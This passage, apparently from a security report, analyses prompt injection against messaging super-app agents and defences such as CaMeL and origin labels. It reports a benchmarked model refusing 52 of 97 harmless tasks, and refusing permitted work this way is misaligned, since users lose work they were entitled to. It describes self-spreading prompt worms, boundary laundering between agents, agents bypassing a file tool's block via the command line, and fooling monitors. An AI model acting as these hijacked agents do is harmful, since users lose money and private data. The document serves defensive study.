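Researchers are still finding problems in how mini-programs identify users. *Demystifying Cookie Sharing Risks in WebView-based Mobile App-in-app Ecosystems* (2025) examined what can go wrong when mini-programs share cookies, the small files that often keep a user logged in. *Mini-Programs, Mega-Problems* (2026) examined login mistakes by running mini-programs and observing their behaviour. Anyone assessing an agent should therefore run ordinary security tests on the mini-programs it uses, as well as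 tests for prompt injection.

### Malicious mini-programs that passed review

WeChat reviews mini-programs before release, but malicious ones still get through. The largest study is *Understanding Miniapp Malware* (2025), by the same three researchers who studied forged requests. Over more than three years, they collected over 4.5 million WeChat mini-programs and identified 19,905 as malicious. They counted a mini-program as malicious only if it matched a pattern from a known case and WeChat had removed it from the market.

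This method makes false accusations unlikely, but it misses any malicious mini-program that WeChat never caught, so the true number is probably higher. The malicious mini-programs often collected private data, spread unauthorised services through sharing between friends, or cheated the advertising system. The study shows that thousands of developers were willing to get a dishonest mini-program through review when there was money in it, but it predates Xiaowei, so it can't show how many would attack an agent.

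### The ClawHub comparison

ClawHub, the market for OpenClaw skills, shows what can happen without such a review. A skill there adds abilities to an agent on the user's own computer, much as a SKILL does for WeChat's agent. ClawHub didn't require a code review for new skills. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the security company Koi Security audited 2,857 skills in early 2026 and found that 341, or about 12%, were malicious. The malicious count later rose to 1,184 as the investigation widened.

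About 0.4% of the mini-programs in the WeChat study were malicious, compared with 12% of skills on ClawHub. WeChat's review probably explains part of the difference, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Koi Security looked for any malicious skill, whereas the WeChat researchers counted only malicious mini-programs that WeChat had already removed. ClawHub was also only weeks old, and a coordinated campaign like the one it suffered, ClawHavoc, can quickly raise the percentage in a small market. The WeChat study still found far more malicious mini-programs than Koi Security found malicious skills.

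WeChat has some advantages over a market like ClawHub. OpenClaw can have broad access to a user's computer, so a malicious skill could read their files or run other programs. A WeChat function runs in a restricted environment and can no longer request a payment by itself. Tencent also controls the whole system, so it can cut off its agent's access to a malicious mini-program for every user at once, whereas deleting a skill from ClawHub doesn't remove the copies people have already installed.

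But WeChat's sandbox contains services that are valuable to an attacker. A criminal who wants Lin's address or phone number, or a false order, doesn't need to reach the files on her phone, because the agent can provide these through functions that work as intended. Hostile user reviews and server replies arrive after the mini-program is approved, so even a very strict code check would not catch them.

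WeChat's agent may also choose the mini-program for the user. Someone installing a ClawHub skill can check who made it, but Lin may ask for noodles and get whichever service the agent selects. According to TMTPost, a new mini-program with a well-written SKILL competes on equal terms with one that has served customers for years, although Tencent hasn't published its ranking rules. If TMTPost is right, an attacker would only have to write a description that the agent prefers, rather than persuade users to install something.

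## Estimating spread and fraud losses

Criminals already steal large sums through messaging apps without help from AI agents. These losses are the best starting point for estimating how much agents could add to them, because most attacks on agents would probably be familiar frauds carried out in new ways.

### Fraud on messaging apps today

Singapore publishes some of the most detailed figures. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports 16,821 scams in the first half of 2026, with losses of about S$410.6 million. Scammers contacted 27.6% of the victims through messaging platforms, more than through any other channel. Cases fell by 33.0% on WeChat, 6.6% on WhatsApp and 2.1% on Telegram from a year earlier, but the police did not give the number of cases on each app. The fall on WeChat may be a poor guide to trends in mainland China, where people use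 the app for far more of their payments.

Singapore's police classify a scam by how the scammer contacted the victim. This can understate the role of messaging apps, because scammers often find people elsewhere and then move the conversation to a chat. Tokyo's Metropolitan Police Department (2026) recorded both the place of first contact and the app in use when the victim lost money. Its provisional figures for the first half of 2026 show a huge difference for LINE, Japan's most popular messaging app:

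| Type of scam | Cases | First contact on LINE | On LINE when the victim lost money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 793 | 105 (13%) | 785 (99%) |
| Romance | 253 | 9 (4%) | 243 (96%) |

Investment scams most often began on Instagram and romance scams on dating apps. Together they cost victims in Tokyo about ¥20 billion. Police in Fukuoka (2026), in southwestern Japan, found that scammers used LINE in over 90% of such cases in 2025, and the average loss there was about ¥10.5 million. Telecompaper's *Japan ransomware attacks hit record in first half of 2026* (2026) puts national losses from internet-enabled fraud at about ¥175.5 billion in six months, up 45%, but doesn't break them down by app.

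According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), people and businesses lost £576.4 million in 2025 to authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks the victim into sending money. About 66% of cases and 32% of losses began online, a category much broader than messaging apps. UK Finance counts each defrauded account as one case, so one person can be counted more than once, and it leaves out failed attempts. The £576.4 million includes £354.3 million that victims later got back.

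Meta's best-known figure is the more than 6.8 million scam-linked WhatsApp accounts it removed in the first half of 2025, reported in the BBC's *WhatsApp deletes over 6.8m accounts linked to scams, Meta says*. A WhatsApp director said that the company had disabled the accounts before the criminals could use them (Dawn, 2025), so the figure doesn't measure how many people lost money. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a newer figure of 10.9 million accounts for 2025, but those were on Facebook and Instagram, according to ThaiCERT's *Meta and 11 Countries Dismantle Southeast Asian Scam Network* (2026).

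Account removals are a poor guide to the amount of fraud. Singapore's police disrupted more than 37,500 WhatsApp lines in the first half of 2026, 13% more than a year earlier, while the number of WhatsApp scams fell. The extra removals may have contributed to the fall, but someone who saw only the removals might conclude that fraud was growing.

None of these sources counts fraud through agents separately, and it's not clear which category it would fall under. Suppose a hostile message redirects Lin's order and she confirms the payment without noticing. UK Finance distinguishes payments that the account holder didn't authorise from those that a criminal tricked her into authorising. Lin authorised the payment, but the attacker tricked her agent rather than her. Her bank would probably record it as an ordinary purchase scam, if she reported it at all. Companies that run agents therefore need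 to keep their own count, because a rise in this kind of fraud might not show up in official statistics.

### Frauds an agent could worsen or reduce

Agents could do most to worsen frauds that depend on one wrong detail, such as business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a supplier or manager to divert a payment. Singapore's 262 cases in the first half of 2026 cost S$57.3 million, almost three times as much as a year earlier. In a common version, the victim receives an invoice with the supplier's real letterhead and new bank details. An agent that prepares payments from messages could copy the new account number, just as Lin's agent copied the wrong address. But a well-designed agent could prevent this fraud by comparing the number with the one on earlier payments.

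In 391 of Singapore's cases, the scammer used a hijacked WhatsApp account to contact the owner's friends, often with a story about an emergency loan. Victims typically discovered the fraud only after checking with the real owner. Scammers currently have to spend time persuading each friend, but if the friends had agents, a scammer could send the same attack text to all the agents at once. If the hijacked account also has an agent, the scammer could use it to search years of chats for friends who have lent money before.

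Agents could increase or reduce online shopping scams, which were Singapore's most common type of scam, with 3,865 cases and an average loss of S$2,160. An agent that picks a shop from its description could pick a fake one, but it could also check the seller's history more thoroughly than most buyers do. ScamShield's *E-Commerce Scams Situation Report (ESSR) 1H 2026* (2026) recommends platforms that verify users against government records and release the money only after delivery. Limiting agents to such platforms would probably reduce this kind of fraud.

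Prompt injection adds much less to investment and romance scams, because the victim already wants to pay. British romance scams involved an average of 9.7 payments each, as the criminal slowly built trust. An agent could be more useful to the victim here. In Singapore, 80.8% of reported scams involved transfers that victims made themselves. An agent that sees both the chat and the payment could point out that someone the user has never met is asking for money again.

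The agent could notice signs of fraud that are hard for one person to see. Singapore's police describe WhatsApp groups that pose as investment classes, in which some scammers play the mentors and others play satisfied students. With the right data from the platform, an agent could warn the user if most of the students had opened their accounts in the same week. Meta already has a simpler version for Messenger. When a chat with a new contact resembles a scam, Messenger can prompt the user to share recent messages for AI analysis, ThaiCERT reported.

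Some victims, however, will probably ignore an app's warning, because even the police can't persuade them. A Singapore law lets police order restrictions on the banking of people who still believe a scammer after officers have spoken to them, and police issued 18 such orders in the law's first year.

A scammer can also write messages to mislead the AI system that checks the chat, for instance by claiming that the bank has already verified the investment. If the system can only issue warnings, the worst result is a missed warning, which leaves the user where she would have been without the system. Telling her that the chat is safe would be more dangerous, since she may then stop checking for herself, so the system should never do this.

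### A formula for losses

A simple formula gives a rough estimate of what one campaign against agents could cost:

**Loss = people targeted × share whose agent reads the message × attack success rate × share of payments completed × average loss**

Suppose an attacker sends a hostile message to 10 million people.

1. The agents of 30% of them read it, which makes 3 million agents.
2. The attack succeeds against 1% of these agents, so 30,000 prepare a payment to the attacker.
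3. In 5% of these cases the payment goes through, usually because the user confirms it without noticing the change. That makes 1,500 payments.
4. The average loss is $500, for a total of $750,000.

All of these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for Xiaowei or any other built-in agent, and changing one at a time shows how uncertain the total is:

| Change to the example | Completed payments | Total loss |
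|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 | $750,000 |
| Attack success rate of 0.1% | 150 | $75,000 |
| Attack success rate of 10% | 15,000 | $7.5 million |
| Only 1% of agents read the message, because most ignore strangers | 50 | $25,000 |
| Half of the payments go through | 15,000 | $7.5 million |
| Average loss of $1,700 | 1,500 | $2.55 million |
| 10% success, half of payments completed and $1,700 lost | 150,000 | $255 million |

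The $1,700 is roughly the average loss in Singapore's e-commerce scams, converted to US dollars. Across all of Singapore's scams, the median loss was S$1,350, but the mean was about S$24,400 because 4.7% of cases involved at least S$100,000. Estimating total losses requires a mean, but the mean for all scams is too high for a hijacked shopping agent, since many of the largest losses come from scammers who spent weeks persuading someone to hand over their savings. The mean for a similar kind of fraud is a better choice.

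The formula multiplies its factors, so halving any one of them halves the loss. A company can work on whichever is easiest to reduce. It may be much easier to stop agents from reading strangers' messages than to halve the success rate of attacks on a model that already resists most of them. Reducing the number of completed fraudulent payments depends on the quality of the confirmation step.

The formula can also be badly wrong even when every input is right on average, because the same people may be vulnerable at several stages. Suppose 10% of users have an older agent that obeys the attack 10% of the time, and the other 90% have one that never does. The average success rate is still 1%. Suppose the users with the older agent are also less careful and let 41% of bad payments through, compared with 1% for everyone else. The average across all users is still 5%. But the attacker now gets 12,300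 payments instead of 1,500, and the loss rises from $750,000 to more than $6 million. An estimate should therefore treat users with different models or habits as separate groups.

A single campaign causing $750,000 in losses would be small compared with existing fraud. Singapore, with about six million people, lost more than 400 times as much to scams in six months. The larger danger is repetition, because an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it each day until the company blocks it. The formula also leaves out harm that doesn't involve a payment, such as the theft of private chats.

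### WeWorm and the WhatsApp worm in Brazil

In the attacks described so far, the attacker has to send every message. A worm makes each victim's device or account pass the attack on to others, so a few infections can become very many. Two recent worms spread through messaging contacts. Neither used prompt injection, but they show how well an attack can spread through contact lists.

*WeWorm* (2026), published on 8 September by the California security company Calif, describes a worm that the company built as a demonstration and that spread through WeChat calls. The worm exploited a memory corruption bug in WeChat's calling software, an error that lets an attacker overwrite parts of a program's memory and run their own commands. The attacker's phone called an iPhone and took over its WeChat account while the iPhone was still ringing. The hijacked iPhone then called an Android phone and took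 that over too.

The attack worked even if the victim didn't answer the call. Declining it stopped that attempt, but the attacker could try again while the victim was asleep. A successful call gave Calif full control of the account, including the ability to read and send messages. The caller had to be on the victim's friend list, but this gave little protection because an attacker could use each hijacked account to call that account's friends.

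Calif used AI to find the bug. It estimated that the bug and first exploit took about two days and the worm another week, although by its own timeline 19 days passed between its engineers learning of the bug and the finished demonstration. TNW's *Researchers used AI to build a WeChat worm that spreads through phone calls* quotes Vinh Nguyen, a former chief data scientist at America's National Security Agency who reviewed the research, as saying that "within hours, you could reach hundreds of millions of devices". His figure is an estimate, since the demonstration used only three phones.

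Calif reported the bug to Tencent on 24 July and confirmed on 28 August that a change on Tencent's servers had blocked the exploit for all users. A 35-day response would be far too slow against a worm that spreads within hours, though Tencent would presumably have acted faster if someone had been using the exploit. Tencent said it had no reason to believe that the bug had affected any users. TNW reported that Calif wouldn't say whether Tencent had fixed the underlying bug or only blocked this exploit.

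The worm in Brazil was a real criminal campaign that began on 29 September 2025. Sophos' *WhatsApp Worm Targets Brazilian Banking Customers* describes how it worked. The victim received a compressed file from a known WhatsApp contact, with a message claiming that it could be viewed only on a computer. Opening the file and the shortcut inside it started commands that tried to switch off Windows' defences and download more software. The worm then tried to send itself to the victim's WhatsApp contacts and install a program for stealing from Brazilian bank and cryptocurrency accounts.

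Sophos, a security company, detected the first stage on more than 1,000 computers belonging to over 400 of its customers. The total number of infections was probably higher, because Sophos only sees its own customers' computers. But it found a tool for controlling the victim's browser in only five cases. That tool probably led to the worm spreading through WhatsApp. None of the infections Sophos observed delivered the banking program.

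This worm required much more action from its victims than WeWorm did. They had to be at a Windows computer, trust the message and open the file. Many people would stop at one of these steps, but the worm could still spread because each infected account might have hundreds of contacts. An agent that opens files for its user could remove some of these steps.

### Prompts that copy themselves

A prompt injection can become a worm if it also contains instructions to send the hostile text to other people, whose agents do the same when they read it. The model has to copy the text accurately enough for it to work again, and the agent must be able to send it, but the attacker doesn't need a bug in the messaging app.

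In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated Morris II, a worm that spreads between AI email assistants. They built test assistants and sent them a message containing a self-copying prompt. When an assistant used the message to write a reply, it copied the prompt into the reply, which could then affect the recipient's assistant. The experiment ran on test systems with models that are now very old, so it shows how such a worm works but not how well it would spread today.

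Later demonstrations used agents that could do more. In 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger built AgentHopper, which spread between coding agents. A hostile instruction in a software project made the agent run a program that planted the instruction in the developer's other projects. Anyone who downloaded one of those projects and opened it with an agent could then spread the instruction further. *ClawWorm* (2026) applied the idea to OpenClaw in a test environment. One message made an agent change its own configuration so that the attack survived a restart. The agent then sent the attack to other agents it encountered.

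A worm in a messaging app may have to wait for its next chance to spread, so survival matters. Xu and colleagues' tests of planted notes suggest that a worm could survive the wait, since agents that saved a hostile instruction usually still followed it several sessions later.

AgentHopper needed different instructions for different coding agents, whereas a worm spreading among users of one built-in agent could probably use the same wording for all of them. But if thousands of these agents suddenly start sending nearly identical text, the company that runs them can stop them all at once.

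### When an attack grows

Whether a worm grows or dies out depends on how many new agents each hijacked agent hijacks in turn:

**New agents per hijacked agent = contacts messaged × share whose agent reads the message × attack success rate × share of onward sends that go through**

If the result is above 1, each round is larger than the last, and if it's below 1, the worm dies out. Epidemiologists use the same threshold for diseases and call the figure the reproduction number.

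Suppose a hijacked agent tries to message 200 contacts, half of the messages go out despite any checks, 40% of the recipients have agents that would read the message, and the attack works on 5% of those agents. Each hijacked agent then hijacks an average of 200 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 2 others, so the number of newly hijacked agents doubles every round. An attacker who starts with 1,000 agents would hijack about a million more in the tenth round. With a limit of five recipients, the average falls to 5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05, and the worm soon dies out.

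These inputs are illustrative too. The table shows what happens when one of them changes and the attacker starts with 1,000 hijacked agents:

| Change to the example | New agents per hijacked agent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Doubles every round |
| Attack success rate of 2.5% | 1 | About 1,000 new agents every round |
| Attack success rate of 1% | 0.4 | Dies out after about 1,670 agents in total |
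| Only 5% of onward sends go through | 0.2 | Dies out after about 1,250 |
| At most five recipients | 0.05 | Dies out after about 1,050 |

With the other inputs fixed, the worm grows only if the success rate is above 2.5%. Success rates against current models range from well below this to far above it, so a more resistant model might stop a worm that would spread quickly through a weaker one. A self-copying prompt probably succeeds less often than an ordinary injection, because the agent has to do more of what the attacker wants.

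A result below 1 can still be costly. At 0.9, each round of infections is only slightly smaller than the last, and the worm reaches about ten times as many agents as the attacker started with. At 0.5, it reaches twice the starting number. A company should therefore aim for a result far below 1, which also leaves room for errors in the estimate.

One likely error is using the average number of contacts. Suppose half of all users have 50 contacts and the other half have 350. The average is 200, but a worm that spreads through contact lists reaches well-connected people more often because they appear on more lists. The people it reaches average about 312 contacts, which raises the example's result from 2 to about 3.1.

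Overlapping friendships, by contrast, slow the worm's spread within a group of friends. Lin and Mei have many of the same friends, so some of the messages from Lin's agent will go to agents that Mei's agent has already hijacked. Others will go to agents that have already resisted the same wording and will probably resist it again. A few people with contacts elsewhere can still carry the worm to new groups.

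The formula also doesn't include how long each round takes. WeWorm took only seconds because the victim didn't have to do anything. If agents read messages only when their users ask, a round might take a day, and the company would have more than a week before the worm in the example reached a million agents. If agents read every message on arrival, the same ten rounds could finish before anyone at the company noticed.

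### What WhatsApp's forwarding limits achieved

WhatsApp has tried limiting recipients, though its aim was to slow rumours spread by people. In 2018, after false rumours had led to lynchings in India, it began testing a limit of five chats per forwarded message there, and in 2019 it extended the limit to the rest of the world. The company said this reduced forwarding by about 25%. In 2020 it set a limit of one chat at a time for messages that had already passed through a chain of five or more forwards, and it reported a 70% fall in the number of these messages.

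Both results are much smaller than the 97.5% reduction in the worm example, where the limit cuts recipients from 200 to five. One reason is that most people never forwarded a message to 200 chats, so the limit changed nothing for them. A strict limit would affect a worm much more because the worm would try to message everyone.

WhatsApp lets a user forward a message to only five chats at a time, but she can forward it again to five more or copy the text into a new message. The extra effort discourages many people, but an agent can easily repeat the action 40 times. An agent that writes the text as a new message would also avoid the stricter forwarding rule from 2020, because WhatsApp wouldn't recognise the message as a forward.

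A 2019 study by Philipe de Freitas Melo and colleagues supports this caution. They simulated forwarding limits with data from public WhatsApp groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. The limits considerably delayed the spread of messages but did not stop highly viral content. Delay helps when a company can use the time to block an attack, but it can't be the only defence.

A limit for agents would have to cover the total number of people an agent messages over a period, including through messages it writes itself. With a limit of only five recipients per send, an agent could still reach 100 people by sending the text 20 times, which would return the worm in the example to a reproduction number of exactly 1.

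## Limiting the agent's permissions

A limit on how many people an agent can message works only if ordinary code counts the recipients and blocks messages to anyone beyond the limit. If the limit is just a sentence in the model's instructions, a hostile message may get the model to ignore it. For every other permission too, code outside the model has to decide whether to allow the action the model proposes.

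### The Instagram account takeovers

Meta broke this rule in 2026 with an AI support assistant for people locked out of their Instagram accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) described the attack from a video that pro-Iran hackers had posted on Telegram:

1. The attacker used a VPN, which disguises a user's location, to appear to be near the account owner's home town.
2. They requested a password reset and chose to chat with the AI assistant.
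3. They asked the assistant to link the account to a new email address, which they controlled.
4. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address.
5. The attacker used the code to reset the password and take over the account.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes the same failure but mentions a reset link instead of a code. The system never checked that the new address matched the one on the account. The attackers could log in only if the owner hadn't turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

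The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 affected people. They date the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, so attackers may have gone undetected for more than six weeks. The number of victims could be somewhat lower, because Meta told Nebraska that its count for that state might include owners who had used the tool legitimately.

404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* describes an attack in which the hackers typed their request for access to the assistant and didn't have to hide any text. Willison (2026) thought the case hardly counted as prompt injection.

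Meta wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in separate code. Meta was right to blame that code. The assistant couldn't recognise an attacker from the request alone, because real customers also lose access to old email addresses and ask to use new ones. Code that compared the two addresses would have refused the attackers no matter what they wrote.

On the day it discovered the attacks, Meta disabled the assistant, removed the faulty code path and cancelled the reset links already sent. It also locked the affected accounts until their owners proved their identity. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) noted reports that the attacks were still going on a few days later. Meta promised to add the missing address check before bringing the assistant back.

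A safer function would take only the account name and send the link to the address on file, so the model couldn't supply a different one. Someone who has lost access to that address would need another way to prove their identity, and code should check that proof too. Similarly, a shop's agent on WhatsApp could issue refunds only to the card used for the purchase.

### Why ordinary app permissions fall short

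A phone's permission settings control which programs may read the user's contacts, but not whose instructions those programs follow. If Lin asks her agent for Mei's number, the agent reads Lin's contacts. If a hostile message gets the agent to collect all her friends' numbers, it reads the same contacts. The phone allows access in both cases.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with operating systems. An operating system keeps programs apart and checks what each one may do. An agent has no such internal divisions, and whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority.

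An old standard for access checks requires that nothing can bypass the check, that an attacker can't tamper with it, and that someone can verify that it works. Rules written in an agent's prompt meet none of these conditions.

Checks in code can also fail if they are in the wrong place. In experiments on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, an agent could write a file through the command line after its file tool had blocked the write. A super-app would have the same problem if its message function blocked unknown recipients but the agent could still message them by opening a chat and tapping "send". The check should therefore run at the point where a message leaves the account, whichever way the agent sends it.

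A second model that approves actions is a weaker safeguard than a fixed rule. Li and colleagues found that such a monitor received text that the agent controlled, so an attacker who had redirected the agent might also be able to mislead the monitor.

### Permissions for one task

The simplest improvement is to give the agent access for one task and then withdraw it. Suppose Lin asks for a table at Lotus House:

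1. Before the agent reads any messages, software classifies her request as a restaurant booking.
2. The software grants permission to read the group's vote and make one booking in the restaurant's mini-program.
3. Code checks every action against this permission.
4. The permission ends when the agent has made the booking, or after ten minutes.

A hostile message in the group can't make the agent read Lin's payment records, because the agent doesn't have that permission for the booking. The software can also use these permissions to keep each task within Meta's Rule of Two. But the software has to choose them before the agent reads the chat, or an attacker could get the agent to request more.

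Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose a general way to limit agents' permissions, in which developers declare what an application's agents may do and separate software enforces those rules. They built a prototype to demonstrate the mechanism but didn't measure how many attacks it stops. They also describe existing tools, such as NVIDIA's OpenShell, which limits an agent's access to files, login details and outside networks. Someone running a connected agent on their own computer could use such a tool.

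A single attack success rate would be misleading for this design because it would depend mostly on which attacks the testers chose. The permission check, if it works, blocks every attack that needs a permission the task lacks, but it doesn't make attacks that use the task's own permissions any less likely to succeed. In the noodle order, the agent needed permission to enter a delivery address, so the check would still have allowed it to enter the attacker's address.

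The loss of usefulness also depends on the task. If Lotus House is full, the agent has to ask Lin again for permission to book Harbour Grill. This is a small nuisance for a dinner booking, but it could make a long task with many surprises very tedious.

Withdrawing a permission doesn't remove hostile text that the agent has already saved. The text can stay in the agent's memory and affect a later task that has the permission the attack needs. Developers also need to limit any helper agents separately. In the coding agents that Li and colleagues tested, helpers inherited all their parent's permissions. If a super-app's agent worked the same way, a helper that only had to read a menu might also be able to place an order.

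### A planner that never sees untrusted text

A stricter design keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison to divide the work between two models. If Lin asks for the noodles Mei recommended, it works like this:

1. A planning model reads Lin's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but no messages. It writes a short program for the whole task.
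2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches Mei's message.
3. The interpreter gives the message to a second model, which has no tools, and asks for the name of the dish.
4. The interpreter stores the answer without showing it to the planning model.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values against the company's rules.

If Mei's message contains an instruction to send Lin's chats to a stranger, only the second model reads it, and that model can't send anything. The planning model has already written the program, so the message can't add a step, though it can still supply a false dish or influence which of the program's branches runs.

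*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises CaMeL's original results as stopping nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark, with comparable task performance. The cost was much larger for some models when Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, adapted the benchmark for groups of agents that share the work. They gave each model 97 harmless tasks and 949 tasks containing an attack:

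| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed without CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

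Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks. Its completion figures in the table cover only the other 45.

CaMeL stopped almost every attack but halved the number of tasks that GPT-4.1 completed. The drop was much smaller for the strongest models. CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's completion rate by 13 percentage points and brought no measurable benefit, because none of the attacks worked on that model even without it. But the attacks in the test were fixed, and a determined attacker would keep trying new wordings. CaMeL's main advantage over a model trained to resist attacks is that its protection of the plan doesn't depend on the wording.

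Most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model had to choose the steps before seeing any data. If Lotus House replies that a booking for six requires a deposit, an ordinary agent can add a payment step, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allowed for a deposit.

The planning model also needs to know the format of each tool's reply in advance, so the researchers had to add the formats to the tool descriptions. In WeChat's developer mode, developers already describe what their functions return. CaMeL would therefore suit developer mode better than automatic mode, where the agent has to interpret a screen it hasn't seen before.

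### Separate agents for reading and acting

A developer can also split the work between two agents. One reads messages but can't send them or make payments, and the other can send and pay but sees only what the first one reports. Splitting an agent doesn't have to make it less useful. When Peters-Gill and colleagues divided one agent's tools among several specialists, the average share of harmless tasks they completed barely changed, from 71.0% to 71.7%.

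The reading agent's report can still pass the attack on to the acting agent. The 36.1% success rate against GPT-4.1 comes from a system that also divided its tools among several agents. It divided them by subject, such as email and calendars, rather than into reading and acting roles, so the figure is only a rough guide. But it shows that dividing the tools isn't enough to prevent attacks.

An attack can succeed even if every agent uses CaMeL. In one experiment, a user asked a group of GPT-5.2 agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a hostile instruction.

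1. The database agent returned the applicants' details, with the instruction among them.
2. The coordinating agent put a summary into its request to the notification agent.
3. The notification agent treated the whole request as its user's words and showed it to its planning model.
4. The planning model added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

Boundary laundering occurs when untrusted text becomes trusted as it passes from one agent to the next. It accounted for every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in one benchmark.

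Multi-CaMeL gives each request between agents two fields, one for instructions and one for values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains anything from a tool's output. The receiving agent's planning model gets the instruction but not the values.

No attack in the benchmark succeeded against multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5's task completion fell further, from 73.2% to 66.0%, while Fable 5's stayed at 84.4%. On a second benchmark of industrial equipment management, task completion fell from 87.5% without CaMeL to 79.5% with multi-CaMeL for GPT-5.5, and from 88.4% to 67.9% for Fable 5. Even a very capable model can therefore become much less useful for some kinds of work.

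Multi-CaMeL assumes that one user gives instructions to the top agent, which delegates to the others. Tencent's test feature, in which Lin's Xiaowei talks to Mei's, doesn't fit this pattern because each agent has its own user. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave such systems for future research. Until someone finds a way to secure them, Lin's agent should treat everything it receives from Mei's as data, never as an instruction.

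### Origin labels in operation

A correct plan can still use a wrong value. In the noodle order, CaMeL would stop Mei's message from adding a step, but the second model might still return the attacker's address if the plan required an address. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any rules about values, so their results don't show how well such rules work.

Rules about values depend on origin labels. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, use four, from most to least trusted:

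- fixed values that the planning model wrote into the program
- values from the user
- text from outside tools
- anything a model extracted from fetched text

When the software combines two values, the result gets the less trusted of their two labels. Code can then enforce a rule such as "never send money if the recipient or the amount is untrusted". For food orders, a similar rule could require the address to come from Lin's request or her saved profile, which would have stopped the attack.

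CaMeLoT extends CaMeL by checking the whole program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a map of possible steps and searches for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it sends that path to the planning model, which can try again. Checking the whole program also allows rules about the order of steps, such as checking the payee before paying. However, CaMeLoT could reproduce only 22 of CaMeL's 28 rules for actions, because some depend on facts that change and so can't be checked in advance, such as who can currently read a shared file.

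Labels can block harmless tasks even when nobody is attacking. Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeL and CaMeLoT on the same 97 harmless tasks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Both systems blocked 17 of them. In the banking set, which is closest to payments in a super-app, they blocked 6 of 16. Another 22 tasks failed under both systems because the program didn't do what the user wanted. A stronger model would probably reduce these failures.

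The labels have to be stored where neither the agent nor an attacker can change them. All three coding agents in Li and colleagues' experiments accepted a forged entry in a saved conversation as the user's own message. An attacker who can forge such entries can give hostile text a trusted label, and the rules will then treat it as trusted.

A phone assistant that reads the screen should treat everything on it as untrusted because, unlike Tencent, it can't label each message with the account that sent it.

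### Paying Li what she asked for

Suppose Lin tells her agent, "Pay Li what she asked for in our chat". Lin chose the payee, but the amount comes from Li's message. CaMeLoT's payment rule would block this request because the amount is untrusted. A more useful rule could allow an untrusted amount if it comes from the account receiving the money and is no more than, say, 200 yuan.

1. The planning model reads Lin's sentence and writes a program that finds Li, gets the amount from their chat and makes one payment.
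2. Software finds Li in Lin's contacts and stores her permanent account ID. If Lin knows two people called Li, it asks her which one she means.
3. The software fetches recent messages from that account and labels them as Li's.
4. A model without tools reads them and returns 180 yuan. The software accepts only a number and labels it as untrusted.
5. Code checks the payee, the source of the amount and the ceiling.
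6. Lin confirms the payment.

| Part of the payment | What the software can guarantee | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | The money goes to the account Lin chose | A criminal may control that account |
| Amount | It is at most 200 yuan, and the model that found it read only Li's messages | The model may pick the wrong number, or Li may ask for too much |
| Number of payments | The agent pays once for this request | Li may ask again tomorrow |
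| Reason | Nothing | The debt may not exist |

These guarantees stop many attackers. A stranger in a group chat can't change the payee or supply the amount, even if their message completely fools the model. Someone who has taken over Li's account can still ask for money, but gets at most 200 yuan per payment. A daily limit is also necessary, because ten such payments would cost Lin 2,000 yuan. Both limits must come from Lin or the platform, never from the chat.

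No label can show that the debt is real. Li's account sent the message, but Li may be lying or mistaken, for example if she has forgotten that Lin already paid. Lin would face the same problem if she paid without an agent, but she might remember the dinner when she read the message. The confirmation should therefore show her Li's message as well as the amount.

Labels can also miss an attacker's influence on a choice. Suppose Lin tells the agent to send Li 100 yuan, or 1,000 if Li says it's an emergency. Both amounts come from Lin, so a simple system marks them as trusted, but Li's message determines which one the agent pays. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that labels that track values but not such choices are insufficient for some programs. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to cover these choices, but Peters-Gill and colleagues report that its software can still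 miss some cases, especially when a value depends on a branch that the program didn't take.

### Useful tasks that strict separation blocks

Many people want an agent because it can act on what others wrote. Lin might ask hers to follow her landlord's instructions for paying a deposit, or to handle whatever her colleagues requested overnight. In the second case, the messages contain the tasks, so the planning model can't write a useful program without reading them. If an agent also refuses about one in six harmless requests, as in the CaMeLoT test, some users will switch to a less restricted agent and lose the protection of these safeguards.

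Better models will solve part of this problem, but Fable 5's loss of 20 percentage points on the industrial tasks suggests they won't solve all of it soon.

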